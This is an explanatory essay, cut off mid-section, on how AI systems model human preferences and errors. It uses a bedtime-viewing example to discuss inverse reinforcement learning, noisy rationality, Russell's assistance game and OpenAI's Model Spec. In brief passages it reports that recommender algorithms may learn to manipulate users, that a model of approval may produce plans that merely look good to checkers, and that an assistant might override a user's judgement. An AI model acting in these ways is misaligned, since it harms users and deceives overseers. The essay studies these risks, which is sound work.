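# How far AI systems need models of human psychology and unanticipated behaviour

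## What it means for an AI system to model the people it serves

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs some representation of that person. A recommender system contains estimates of what its users will click on, a self-driving car contains estimates of where a pedestrian will step next, and a chatbot trained on people's ratings contains estimates of which answers people approve of. Each of these is a human model, meaning any part of an AI system, written by hand or learned from data, that represents what people want, believe or will do. Researchers in AI safety, cognitive science and economics disagree about how much psychology a human model has to contain. The disagreement matters most when people act against their own stated aims.

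Ana tells her AI assistant, which runs her calendar and television, that she wants to be asleep by midnight. But most nights, when an episode of her series ends shortly before twelve, she watches another. If an episode ends shortly before twelve tonight, should the assistant queue the next one, refuse to, or ask her?

Many people live like this. *Bedtime procrastination* (2014) defines the habit as failing to go to bed at the intended time when nothing external prevents it. Economists have measured something close to the television part of the habit. In *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2025) studied an American platform for short dramas and found that viewers watched 23 episodes, or 82%, more than they had intended. According to the later abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), paying viewers top up their accounts from a menu of amounts, and the amount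 they choose implies how much they plan to watch. A field experiment described by Brookings (2026) attributed about a third of social media use to self-control problems and found that people were willing to pay for an app that limits their use.

### Prediction, inference and welfare

"Modelling Ana" can mean any of three easily confused tasks: predicting what she will do, inferring what she wants, or judging what would be good for her. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe the first two as running in opposite directions. A forward model predicts a person's behaviour from assumptions about her beliefs and goals, and an inverse model infers her beliefs and goals from her behaviour.

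An assistant can easily predict what a viewer will do without modelling her psychology. The rule "she will watch another episode" is right most nights, but it doesn't help the assistant decide whether to queue one.

Many online platforms assume that what users do is what users want, which economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. Their formal model splits each user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each item, there is some probability that the impulsive self continues straight to the next; otherwise the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. At some random point,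 the forward-looking self stops benefiting from the session. Longer sessions would mean happier users if there were no impulsive self, but with one, a platform that changes its content and sees sessions lengthen cannot tell from their length alone whether the content has become better or merely harder to resist. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only objective is its users' welfare, so the mistake comes from its model of users and would occur even without any commercial motive.

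Even if the assistant establishes that Ana, on reflection, wants to be asleep at midnight, it may still not know what is good for her. She may have picked midnight because she is wrong about how much sleep she needs, or watching the series may be the only hour she spends with her husband. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences from considered ones, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. Considered preferences are closer to welfare, but someone has to decide what information is adequate and how much self-control is sufficient. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar decision when they treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones, a reasonable stipulation that no viewing record could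 confirm.

Knowing what is good for someone doesn't help predict what they will do either. A sleep doctor might know exactly what would be good for Ana and have no idea whether she will press play.

The tasks also differ in field data. *Can't Stop* (2026) followed 104 people for a week and compared ways of interrupting endless scrolling on short-video apps. A plain pop-up worked better than visual and vibrating signals that gradually grew stronger, but the interventions that cut screen time were not always the ones users found acceptable. An assistant could therefore know what would get Ana to bed without knowing whether she would accept it.

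### Reward functions, planners and inverse reinforcement learning

To state the inference problem exactly, researchers divide a person into two parts. The reward function is a numerical statement of how much she values each outcome. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns her reward function into behaviour, and it holds her foresight along with her impatience, forgetfulness and habits. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward function from observed behaviour. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it.)

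The method has worked at scale in Google Maps, which Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published use (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Engineers used data from 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains that an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm infers the reward by inverting an assumed model of how behaviour follows from it. The inferred reward depends heavily on that model, because behaviour alone cannot determine both. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner,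 or mapping from rewards to behaviour, connects the two. Their proof chooses a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward. Better prediction would not solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

At least four accounts fit Ana's evenings:

- She values the episode more than the sleep, and plans well.
- She values the sleep more, but her planner gives extra weight to whatever is immediate (present bias).
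- She is indifferent, and watches out of habit.
- She values the sleep more, and her planner reliably picks the worse of any two options.

Nobody believes the last one, but her viewing log cannot rule it out. All four lead to the same prediction for tonight but to conflicting advice about the queue. Her remark about midnight does not settle the matter by itself, because speaking is also behaviour, and a system needs some assumption about how her words relate to what she wants. It needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are claims about the reward or the planner that no amount of observation can supply.

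Researchers do make such assumptions, sometimes without much fuss. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of how people read serial fiction. To estimate the value of each episode, Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the value of leaving at zero. For Ana, that would make stopping worth as much at ten in the evening as at half past midnight, which contradicts her stated bedtime. Rawat and Rust warn that if an assumption like this is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

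### Noisy rationality

The most common assumption about the planner is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the rule as

P(a) ∝ exp(β·U(a))

where P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, U(a) is the value she can expect from it, and β is the rationality parameter, which says how reliably she picks the better option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes this as the standard model of human decisions, including in the training of language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers.

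When two options differ in value by d, a person chooses the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β·d)). Suppose sleep by midnight is worth one unit more to Ana than the episode, so d = 1. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so she chooses sleep on half of nights. She chooses it on 73% of nights at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3, and the share approaches 100% as β grows.

The formula depends only on the product β·d. A person with β = 3 and a gap of one unit behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 and a gap of three, so repeated choices between the same two options cannot separate how much she cares from how reliable she is. A worse defect for Ana's case is that the rule gives the better option more than half the probability whenever β is above zero. It therefore implies that someone who watches another episode most nights prefers the episode.

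Her stated wish barely changes that conclusion. Suppose the assistant considers two possibilities, that sleep is worth one unit more to her than the episode or one unit less, and starts with even odds. Over ten nights, she watches on eight and stops on two. At β = 1, each choice multiplies the odds by about 2.7 in favour of whatever she chose, so after ten nights the odds are about 400 to 1 that she prefers the episode. If the assistant counts her remark about midnight as one more noisy choice, the odds drop to about 150 to 1. At β = 3, the same evidence gives odds of more than three million to one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, through both theory and experiment, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference. In this example, the harm arises because a high β makes the assistant treat every lapse as strong evidence of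 what she wants.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying β with the expected reliability of each piece of feedback. If Ana's late-night choices get a β of 0.1 and her daytime statement gets a β of 3, the same eleven observations yield odds of about 11 to 1 that she prefers sleep. The conclusion reverses only because of a decision about which of Ana's choices to trust, and making that decision requires a theory of when people err.

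### Where unanticipated behaviour comes from

Unanticipated behaviour is behaviour to which a system's model of people gave little or no probability, so what counts as unanticipated depends on the model. Ana's one early night in a fortnight would be unanticipated for an assistant that had only her viewing log, but not for her sister, who knows about Ana's flight the next morning. Unanticipated behaviour has three sources, which call for different remedies.

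One source of unanticipated behaviour is random variation. If β is 3 and Ana values sleep one unit more than another episode, she will still watch the episode on about 17 nights a year. A single such night doesn't show that the model is wrong, but ten in a fortnight would.

Another is a cause that the model leaves out. Rawat and Rust point out that economists usually attribute apparent randomness to something that the person can see and the observer cannot, so a choice that is definite to her looks random from outside. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning more often build the randomness into the behaviour itself. Both assumptions give the same formula for choice probabilities, so an engineer cannot tell from a good fit which is true. The difference matters in practice because a hidden cause can change overnight, and because someone can discover it. Scientific American reports that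 not all scientists accept that late bedtimes are merely a matter of self-control, and that some have turned to chronotype, the setting of a person's body clock. If Ana's body is not ready for sleep until one, an assistant that refuses her the episode at midnight leaves her lying awake for an hour.

Ho and Griffiths stress that people also adapt their behaviour to the machine they are dealing with, so its designer has to consider how people will interpret the machine as well as how it models them. Even a trivial feature can change what a system observes. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), 38 of 76 regular viewers switched off autoplay, which starts the next episode after five seconds. They watched 21 minutes less a day than the group that kept it on, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. If an assistant learned Ana's habits with autoplay on,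 what it learned would partly reflect autoplay. If it then starts refusing episodes, she may reach for her phone, or stop telling it when she means to sleep.

Stuart Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a person who knows a machine is learning from her may try to teach it, which makes her behaviour more informative than behaviour recorded without her knowledge. But he also argues that algorithms that select content to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. If he is right, a system may predict its users better only because it has changed them.

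### Four views and where they part

One view is that an AI system should infer people's aims through a theory of their errors. In Russell's proposal, a leading example, the machine starts out uncertain about human preferences and treats behaviour as its main evidence. A second view is that designers should build in evolved motivations. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that a system could begin with the drives that humans share with other mammals and refine them by observation. A third view is that a system can acquire its model of people by training on enough human data, so nobody has to write the psychology down. A fourth is that AI systems should model people as little as possible. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, worry that a system with a good model of human approval will produce plans that look good to the people checking them, whether or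 not they are good.

These views differ on whether cognitive science and behavioural economics can supply a theory of human error good enough to build on, and on how much damage a wrong theory does. They also differ on how much of human behaviour any method could predict, how close current systems come to that limit, and what the assistant should do when Ana does something it had assigned zero probability.

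## The view that AI systems must infer what people want from flawed behaviour

Of the four views, the one that relies on a theory of human error has the most developed mathematics, and Russell is its best-known advocate. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he discusses the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost a match to the program AlphaGo. In a game he lost, Lee at some point played a move that guaranteed defeat. A machine that assumed he played perfectly would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. People conclude that he wanted to win but couldn't see far enough ahead, because they know Go is too complicated for a person to calculate. The move is consistent with both explanations, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of how human thinking falls short. Russell holds that machines will need enough of that knowledge to infer people's preferences from imperfect acts.

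### Russell's principles and the assistance game

Russell sets out three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as it can. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The assistance game states these principles mathematically. In its simplest form, a person and a machine receive the same payoff, which is set by the person's reward function. Only the person knows this function. The machine starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have, revises those probabilities as it watches her act, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. If Ana's assistant played this game, it would gain nothing from keeping her watching unless she gained too, and it would not know for certain whether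 an episode or an hour of sleep would benefit her more.

Russell argues that the assistant's uncertainty about Ana's reward function matters because further evidence can arrive while the assistant is running. If it could never learn anything more about her, the uncertainty would change little, because the assistant could average over its guesses and treat the average as her reward function. Under certain assumptions about its starting beliefs, a machine that solves the game is on average no worse for the person than having no machine, and it has no incentive to stop her from switching it off.

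However, all of that evidence comes through the person's planner. Researchers usually solve the basic game by assuming that the person acts well on what she knows, which would mislead Ana's assistant about her late nights. They have extended the game to people who are imperfectly rational and to people who do not know their own preferences, but each extension needs an account of how the person goes wrong, which the game itself cannot provide.

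*Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of Russell's book by a researcher who had spent two summers at his centre, considers this dependence a weakness. The machine would have to model people's mistakes while also inferring their beliefs and wants, and the reviewer worries that the plan fails if any of the three is not accurate enough. The reviewer leans towards a machine that takes whichever action it predicts a person would rate highest after considering it at length. A commenter replied that somebody would still have to specify what "considering it at length" means. For Ana, it presumably means the opinion she would give when rested and in no hurry, and anyone who trusts that opinion over the one she gives at midnight is already making an assumption about when she errs.

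### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2023) reach a similar position in *The Inversion Problem*, starting from the everyday practice of machine learning. They call a task an "inversion problem" when its real goal involves a mental state that the data do not record, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement. A system then has to infer that state from behaviour.

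Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare inferring what people want from their behaviour to using sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long a sound takes to return, but to work out how far away the nearest object is, they also need the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Collecting more echoes would not remove the need for this physics. Kleinberg and Mullainathan think that in many applications behavioural data only seem easier to interpret than echoes, because a click seems to mean that someone liked something.

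Their best evidence comes from an audit of two Facebook algorithms. Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, and People You May Know ranks possible new friends. In the United States, Feed ranked posts by friends of a different race lower, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in the content. In India, it did the same to posts by Muslim friends of Hindu users. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally.

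Two other findings don't depend on people's answers to questions about race and religion, which may have been merely polite. People You May Know showed no such pattern, and users choose new friends much more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory version of a recommender system, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The most likely explanation is that quick, automatic choices carry a bias that slower ones don't, and that Feed learned from the quick ones.

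The same difficulty arises when a system learns from experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, so an algorithm that learns from their diagnoses also learns from the ones they made while tired. In baseball, the rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call an irregular oval that is shorter and wider. A hypothetical robot umpire that learned from their calls would reproduce the oval, and the better it predicted umpires, the more closely it would match that oval. Anyone can check the umpires' calls against the rule book, but there is no similar reference for the correct number of episodes for Ana.

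Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest that a platform could begin by comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end, and looking more closely at content where the two diverge. It could also carefully survey a small sample of users, learn how their answers relate to their clicks, and apply that relation to everyone else. Search engines have already benefited from a partial correction of this sort, which did not require explaining the rest of the searcher's psychology. People click on the top results partly because of their position. Researchers measured this effect by tracking eye movements, and ranking algorithms could then allow for it.

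Beyond such cases, the proposal is mostly a research programme. A system needs an estimate of how large people's errors are, but psychology more often establishes only their direction. Present bias is one of the few errors for which economists have a formula with measurable parameters. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say they know of no formal techniques yet that combine psychology with machine learning to solve inversion problems.

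They also suspect that inversion problems are more common than problems of pure prediction, and say they struggled to think of cases where behaviour shows plainly what people want. That may go too far, since the Google Maps engineers improved their routes by assuming that travellers choose fairly sensibly, presumably because drivers seldom make impulsive turns they later regret. Systems seem to need more psychology for activities where people's habits stray further from their aims, such as watching television late at night.

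### How longer sessions can leave a viewer worse off

The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues puts numbers on that hard case. It describes a session with four quantities:

- v is the average value that Ana's forward-looking self gets from an episode while she still benefits from watching.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time, here sleep.
- q is the probability, after each episode, that she would still benefit from another.
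- p is the probability that an episode hooks her impulsive self, so that the next one starts whatever her forward-looking self thinks. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.

The session has two phases. In the first, Ana is watching episodes that she is glad to watch. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) episodes on average, and each is worth v − W to her, because she gains the episode and gives up the sleep. Then comes the point at which she has had enough. If the last episode hooked her impulsive self, though, she cannot leave yet, and she goes on until an episode fails to hook it. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) episodes on average. Each one costs her W, since she loses the sleep and gains nothing. Adding the phases together gives

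expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Her forward-looking self can foresee both phases. If expected welfare is negative, she doesn't turn the television on.

Suppose an episode is worth 2 to Ana, the sleep it displaces is worth 1, and q is 0.5, so she wants two episodes on an average night. The table shows what happens as a streaming service makes its programmes harder to stop watching and changes nothing else.

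| Moreishness (p) | Episodes she wants | Further episodes | Session length | Her welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | none, because she stays away | none | 0 | 0 |

The service has data only on session lengths, which rise from two episodes to three and then to four. If it treats viewing as a measure of enjoyment, it will count each rise as a success, even though each one makes Ana worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero welfare, so she would be just as well off without the service.

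Slightly beyond that level, she cancels her subscription. The service did not anticipate losing its most engaged viewer, because her viewing had not declined beforehand. Its model did not include her impulsive self, so it could not represent the harm that was building up.

Suppose instead that the service had made programmes that Ana wants to keep watching for longer, with p at zero and q at 0.75. Her average session would again have grown from two episodes to four, but her welfare would have doubled from 2 to 4.

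In the model, engagement can also diverge from welfare without impulsive behaviour, when content holds people for longer but gives them less per item. An example is a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Conversely, Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A platform for chess lessons might meet those conditions.

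The model proves that this failure is possible but cannot show how often it occurs. It also assumes that Ana correctly predicts her own lapses before she starts watching, which many viewers don't do. A viewer who underestimated their lapses would keep subscribing even though it left them worse off. Bao's study of short dramas suggests that the second phase can be long.

### Why neither more data nor simplicity settles what Ana wants

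A platform cannot completely solve this problem by collecting better data than session lengths, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even for an observer who can predict the person perfectly in every situation. For example, Ana asks the assistant at six in the evening to get her to bed by midnight, and at midnight she plays another episode. Each account in the next table reproduces both facts.

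| Account | What she values | How she chooses | What would serve her at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Making the request is worth 1 at six and watching is worth 1 at midnight; everything else is worth 0 | She takes the option worth most | Playing the episode |
| Present-biased | Sleep is worth 3 and the episode 2 | She halves the value of anything that is not immediate, then takes the option worth most | Helping her to stop |
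| Anti-rational | Making the request is worth −1 at six and watching is worth −1 at midnight; everything else is worth 0 | She takes the option worth least | Stopping her, although she did not want to make the request either |

In the present-biased account, sleep and the episode are both hours away at six, so she values sleep at 1.5 and the episode at 1, and asks for the early night. At midnight the episode is immediate and has its full value of 2, while the benefit of sleep is still in the future and counts for only 1.5.

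Scientists can dismiss absurd accounts like the anti-rational one by preferring the simplest account that fits the facts. This rule, known as Occam's razor, solves the same problem in many other kinds of inference, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that it fails here. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

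They argue that a complete account of Ana, with both planner and reward function, cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces that behaviour. The rational account is almost exactly that short, since a very short recipe builds it from her behaviour: give a value of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, then have her choose the highest value. The anti-rational account needs only a couple more minus signs. An account in which she values nothing and follows a fixed list of habits is about as short.

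The present-biased account has no such guarantee. Two facts about one evening make it look compact, but an account of Ana's whole life would have to state what she values and the size of every bias she has in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an anchoring experiment in which the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong that effect is in each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore tend to favour the degenerate accounts over the sensible one.

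That last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and that centuries of work have produced no simple formula for separating aims from errors. A critic could reasonably reply that one may still be found. But another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and every value in any account of Ana, including the correct one, leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. So even if somebody found the correct account, we could not use simplicity to distinguish it from one in which she wants the opposite.

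A system that knows nothing about the reward function risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever such a system does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half that of the worst available mistake.

These proofs require a "reasonable" programming language, where operations like reversing a sign take little space, because someone could otherwise design a language to make any chosen account short. They also assume that the system can use only behaviour and simplicity, and they do not establish how much more it would need. People agree surprisingly often about one another's aims and lapses, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They hope that a small set of such assumptions, combined with enough data, would be sufficient. One possibility is to start with a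 planner close to noisy rationality and adjust it to fit the data.

Even assuming that Ana is rational would leave some ambiguity about what she wants. Rawat and Rust explain that a rational agent's behaviour in one environment is consistent with many reward functions. An assistant might infer that Ana enjoys lying down, when she actually values the sleep that follows. At home the two always go together, so the mistake does no harm. After a flight across six time zones, lying down brings no sleep, and the two reward functions lead to different advice. Observing a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments can resolve this ambiguity by determining her rewards up to a constant, but it does not resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward.

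Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a closely related puzzle the "easy goal inference problem". A system has unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of what a person would do in any situation, and it must find any reasonable approximation of what she wants. The problem is easy in that it removes every practical obstacle, yet nobody knows how to solve it. A more accurate model of the person does not help, because it reproduces her mistakes without distinguishing them from the rest of her behaviour. A system that cannot tell which of her acts are mistakes can imitate her, but it has no basis for getting her more of what she wants than she could herself.

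These arguments imply that any system presented as serving what people want, and not just predicting what they do, contains a theory of human error, even if its designers never wrote one down. For example, a recommender system that treats every click as a preference is built on the theory that people do not make mistakes. The arguments do not favour any particular theory of error.

### Whether people can simply say what they want

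Inferring what Ana wants from her behaviour can seem needlessly indirect. She has already told the assistant that she wants to be asleep by midnight, and the obvious approach is to believe her.

In practice asking helps a great deal. Kleinberg and colleagues show how a platform could use even a modest survey. If people's satisfaction rises with the length of a session up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish, and the platform might help its users to stop. A platform could also ask people how long they want to stay and compare the answer with how long they do stay. In the two-selves model the difference is the length of the unwanted second phase. (Reducing that difference to zero is not a sensible goal in itself, because someone who never visits has no unwanted viewing either.)

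But people's statements also contain errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people judged their own values. In another study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People are also partly blind to their own biases, so their statements are poor evidence about which of their choices are biased.

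Ana's case is simpler. She says one thing at six, and at midnight she sincerely says that she wants to know how the episode ends. Most people would trust the earlier, calmer statement, which again requires a theory of when people err. So asking people reduces the need for the rest of the theory, often by a lot, but doesn't eliminate it.

### Whether there is a true preference to recover

A deeper objection is that people have no underlying, error-free preferences to infer. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise economists who treat a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, a researcher can work out what the inner agent prefers by correcting for the errors that the shell introduces. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that psychology offers no evidence that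 such an agent exists.

Customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter, so a woman may choose cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. Neither choice need be a mistake. She may simply want cake more when she is looking at it, and perfect reasoning would not change that. If her wants depend on the display, she has no underlying preference between cake and fruit. Ana may be the same, wanting sleep at six and the story at midnight, with no fact about which of the two reflects who she really is.

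Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people often construct their preferences in the moment from values that they cannot always measure on one scale, and that a single reward function leaves those values out. They propose aligning AI systems with standards appropriate to each system's social role, such as assistant, rather than with preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

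Even supporters of inversion accept part of this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain in a note that they use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". Their position therefore relies on deliberate choice as an adopted standard rather than a discovered fact about what people want.

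The objection succeeds against the strong claim that each person has a hidden reward function which a good enough theory of error would uncover, but it does much less to weaken the practical case for such a theory. The assistant still has to do something at midnight, and each option favours one of Ana's conflicting wishes. An agreed standard for assistants might require it to honour a request that a user made earlier and calmly. Following that standard would take psychological judgement, because the assistant would have to distinguish a lapse from a change of mind, as when Ana learns that her morning meeting is off and decides to enjoy herself. The critics would have the system look for a decision that Ana would stand by instead of a hidden reward function, but her behaviour is only indirect evidence of that decision too.

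### Instructions as evidence in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI reasons that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover.

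The Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest evidence of what people value, but not as the whole of what a model serves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. In Russell's terms, a user's words are now one of several kinds of behaviour from which to infer a reward function.

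The Spec differs from Russell on how far a model may act on its inference about what a user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, which is least useful in cases users did not foresee, and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which replaces the user's judgement with its own. The Spec's example is a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it later. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

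Under this rule, Ana's assistant might mention her bedtime when she reaches for the next episode, then play the episode if she still wants it. The assistant needs a theory of her errors to know what to bring up, but it doesn't use that theory to overrule her. This is a more limited use than Russell has in mind, and a rougher theory is good enough for it, because an unnecessary reminder takes a few seconds of Ana's time, while an unjustified refusal could spoil her evening.

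Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the Spec's new examples, so the examples teach a model little about difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case because the user gave no earlier instruction to hold it back. Ana's case is harder because her request at six and her tap on the play button at midnight are both clear instructions.

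## The view that evolved human motivations should be built in

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about one another's aims that they did not learn from observation. Natural selection is an obvious candidate for the source of these assumptions. Ana can assume that a stranger from any country dislikes pain, likes some company and would grieve for a dead child, because they belong to the same social species. An AI system inherits no such assumptions. Supporters of the second view therefore want designers to build in evolved motivations, meaning drives such as care, fear and play that natural selection explains and that humans at least partly share with other animals.

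### Mammalian values as a starting assumption

Sarma and Hay divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. If Ana watches her series with her husband, she draws on all three. Other mammals also like to stay close to their companions, but only humans can follow the plot of a series, and television is a recent cultural invention.

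On this view, human thought and culture developed much of what people call values from a simpler core. A system could begin with that core and learn the rest. Sarma and Hay imagine a system that starts with mammalian goals and gradually learns the subtler parts of human values by analysing the world's digitised literature, films and news.

Sarma and Hay illustrate what can go wrong without the right values by describing a household robot that cooks, cleans and watches over the house. It correctly works out that the family's pet is nutritious but doesn't recognise what the animal means to them, and serves it for dinner. The robot does this because its designers never gave it any idea of why people keep pets, not out of malice. Sarma and Hay admit that the family would probably notice odd behaviour beforehand, and that the line between pets and food is blurred on a farm, where one animal may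 be both.

A robot built to assume that people have mammalian motivations would predict that they form bonds and suffer when those bonds break. It would still have to learn by observation that a particular family is attached to its cat but treats chicken as food.

An example with invented numbers shows how much observation the assumption could save. Suppose the family can safely leave the robot alone in the kitchen once it puts the odds that the cat is a companion, and not food, at 1,000 to 1 or higher. Each evening it sees someone stroke the cat, which triples the odds. A robot that starts with even odds needs seven evenings, while one that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of companionship needs three. But if its designers got the biology wrong and it starts at 99 to 1 in favour of food, it needs eleven. If they made it certain that cats are food, it will never reach the required odds.

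Sarma and Hay hope for the kind of saving the second robot makes. A system that needs fewer examples has fewer chances to do harm while learning, and some methods that would otherwise take too much computing power might become practical.

Nobody appears to have tested whether starting from evolved motivations improves value learning. Sarma and Hay report no experiment, but they suggest that researchers might one day apply inverse reinforcement learning to large collections of video and compare the goals it infers from films of people with those it infers from films of other mammals. That would measure how much the two sets of goals overlap, but not whether the overlap helps a system learn what a particular person wants. A more direct test would give two systems the same observations of the same people, start only one from evolved motivations, and compare how well each identified the choices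 those people still endorsed later.

### Panksepp's seven emotional systems

The content of the starting assumption comes mainly from Jaak Panksepp, who coined the term "affective neuroscience" for the study of how brains produce emotion across species. He identified seven emotional systems and capitalized their names to distinguish them from the everyday words.

| System | What it drives | How it might appear in Ana's life |
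|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploring and looking for resources | She wants to know what happens in the next episode |
| RAGE | Attacking a particular threat or rival | She snaps at an assistant that refuses to play it |
| FEAR | Freezing, and then fleeing | She lies rigid after a noise downstairs |
| LUST | Courtship and reproduction | She and her husband go to bed early |
| CARE | Looking after offspring and loved ones | She stays up to comfort her sister on the phone |
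| PANIC/GRIEF | Distress at separation, which pushes an animal back towards company | She sleeps badly when her husband is away |
| PLAY | Play-fighting in the young, joking in adults | She and her husband make fun of the plot |

Different motivational systems can produce the same act. If Ana watches a fourth episode, she may be curious about the story, or she may be lonely because her husband is travelling. The assistant's best response depends on which it is, since a lonely Ana might get to bed sooner after a call to her sister than after a refusal. The assistant could learn from a viewing log that she watches more when her husband is away, but only if it thought to look for that pattern.

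The evidence for the systems comes largely from experiments on animals. Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, reports that electrical stimulation of evolutionarily old regions beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, readily evokes powerful emotional responses. Davis and Montag (2019), in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, review the findings sympathetically; Davis had written a book with Panksepp. For his dissertation, Panksepp used such stimulation to make rats either attack another rat angrily or bite a mouse in a quiet, predatory way. The rats would work to switch off the stimulation that made them angry and to switch on the stimulation that made them hunt. Researchers later attributed the hunting to the SEEKING system.

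Panksepp had also noticed that people in withdrawal from opioids resemble people distressed by a broken relationship. He suspected that the brain's own opioids were involved in attachment, and his group found that low doses of morphine reduced crying in puppies distressed by separation.

Other experiments suggest that these emotions do not depend on the cortex. Rats that lost their cortex soon after birth played as much as other young rats. When 16 graduate students watched a pair of rats for half an hour and tried to pick out the one without a cortex, most chose the intact animal. By contrast, damage to a small region deep in the brain made rats pin each other 73% less often during play. Children born without a cerebral cortex still smile, laugh and cry at appropriate moments.

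These results are good evidence that mammals share some brain systems for emotion. They don't establish that there are exactly seven, and Davis and Montag concede that much more research is needed before anyone can be sure of the number. The results also concern how the brain produces emotions, whereas Ana's assistant has to infer them from the behaviour of an adult whose cortex regulates her emotions and has learned from decades of experience. When one rat pins another, that is fairly direct evidence of play, but a person might press a button on a remote control for almost any reason.

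### Evolutionary psychology as a definition of human values

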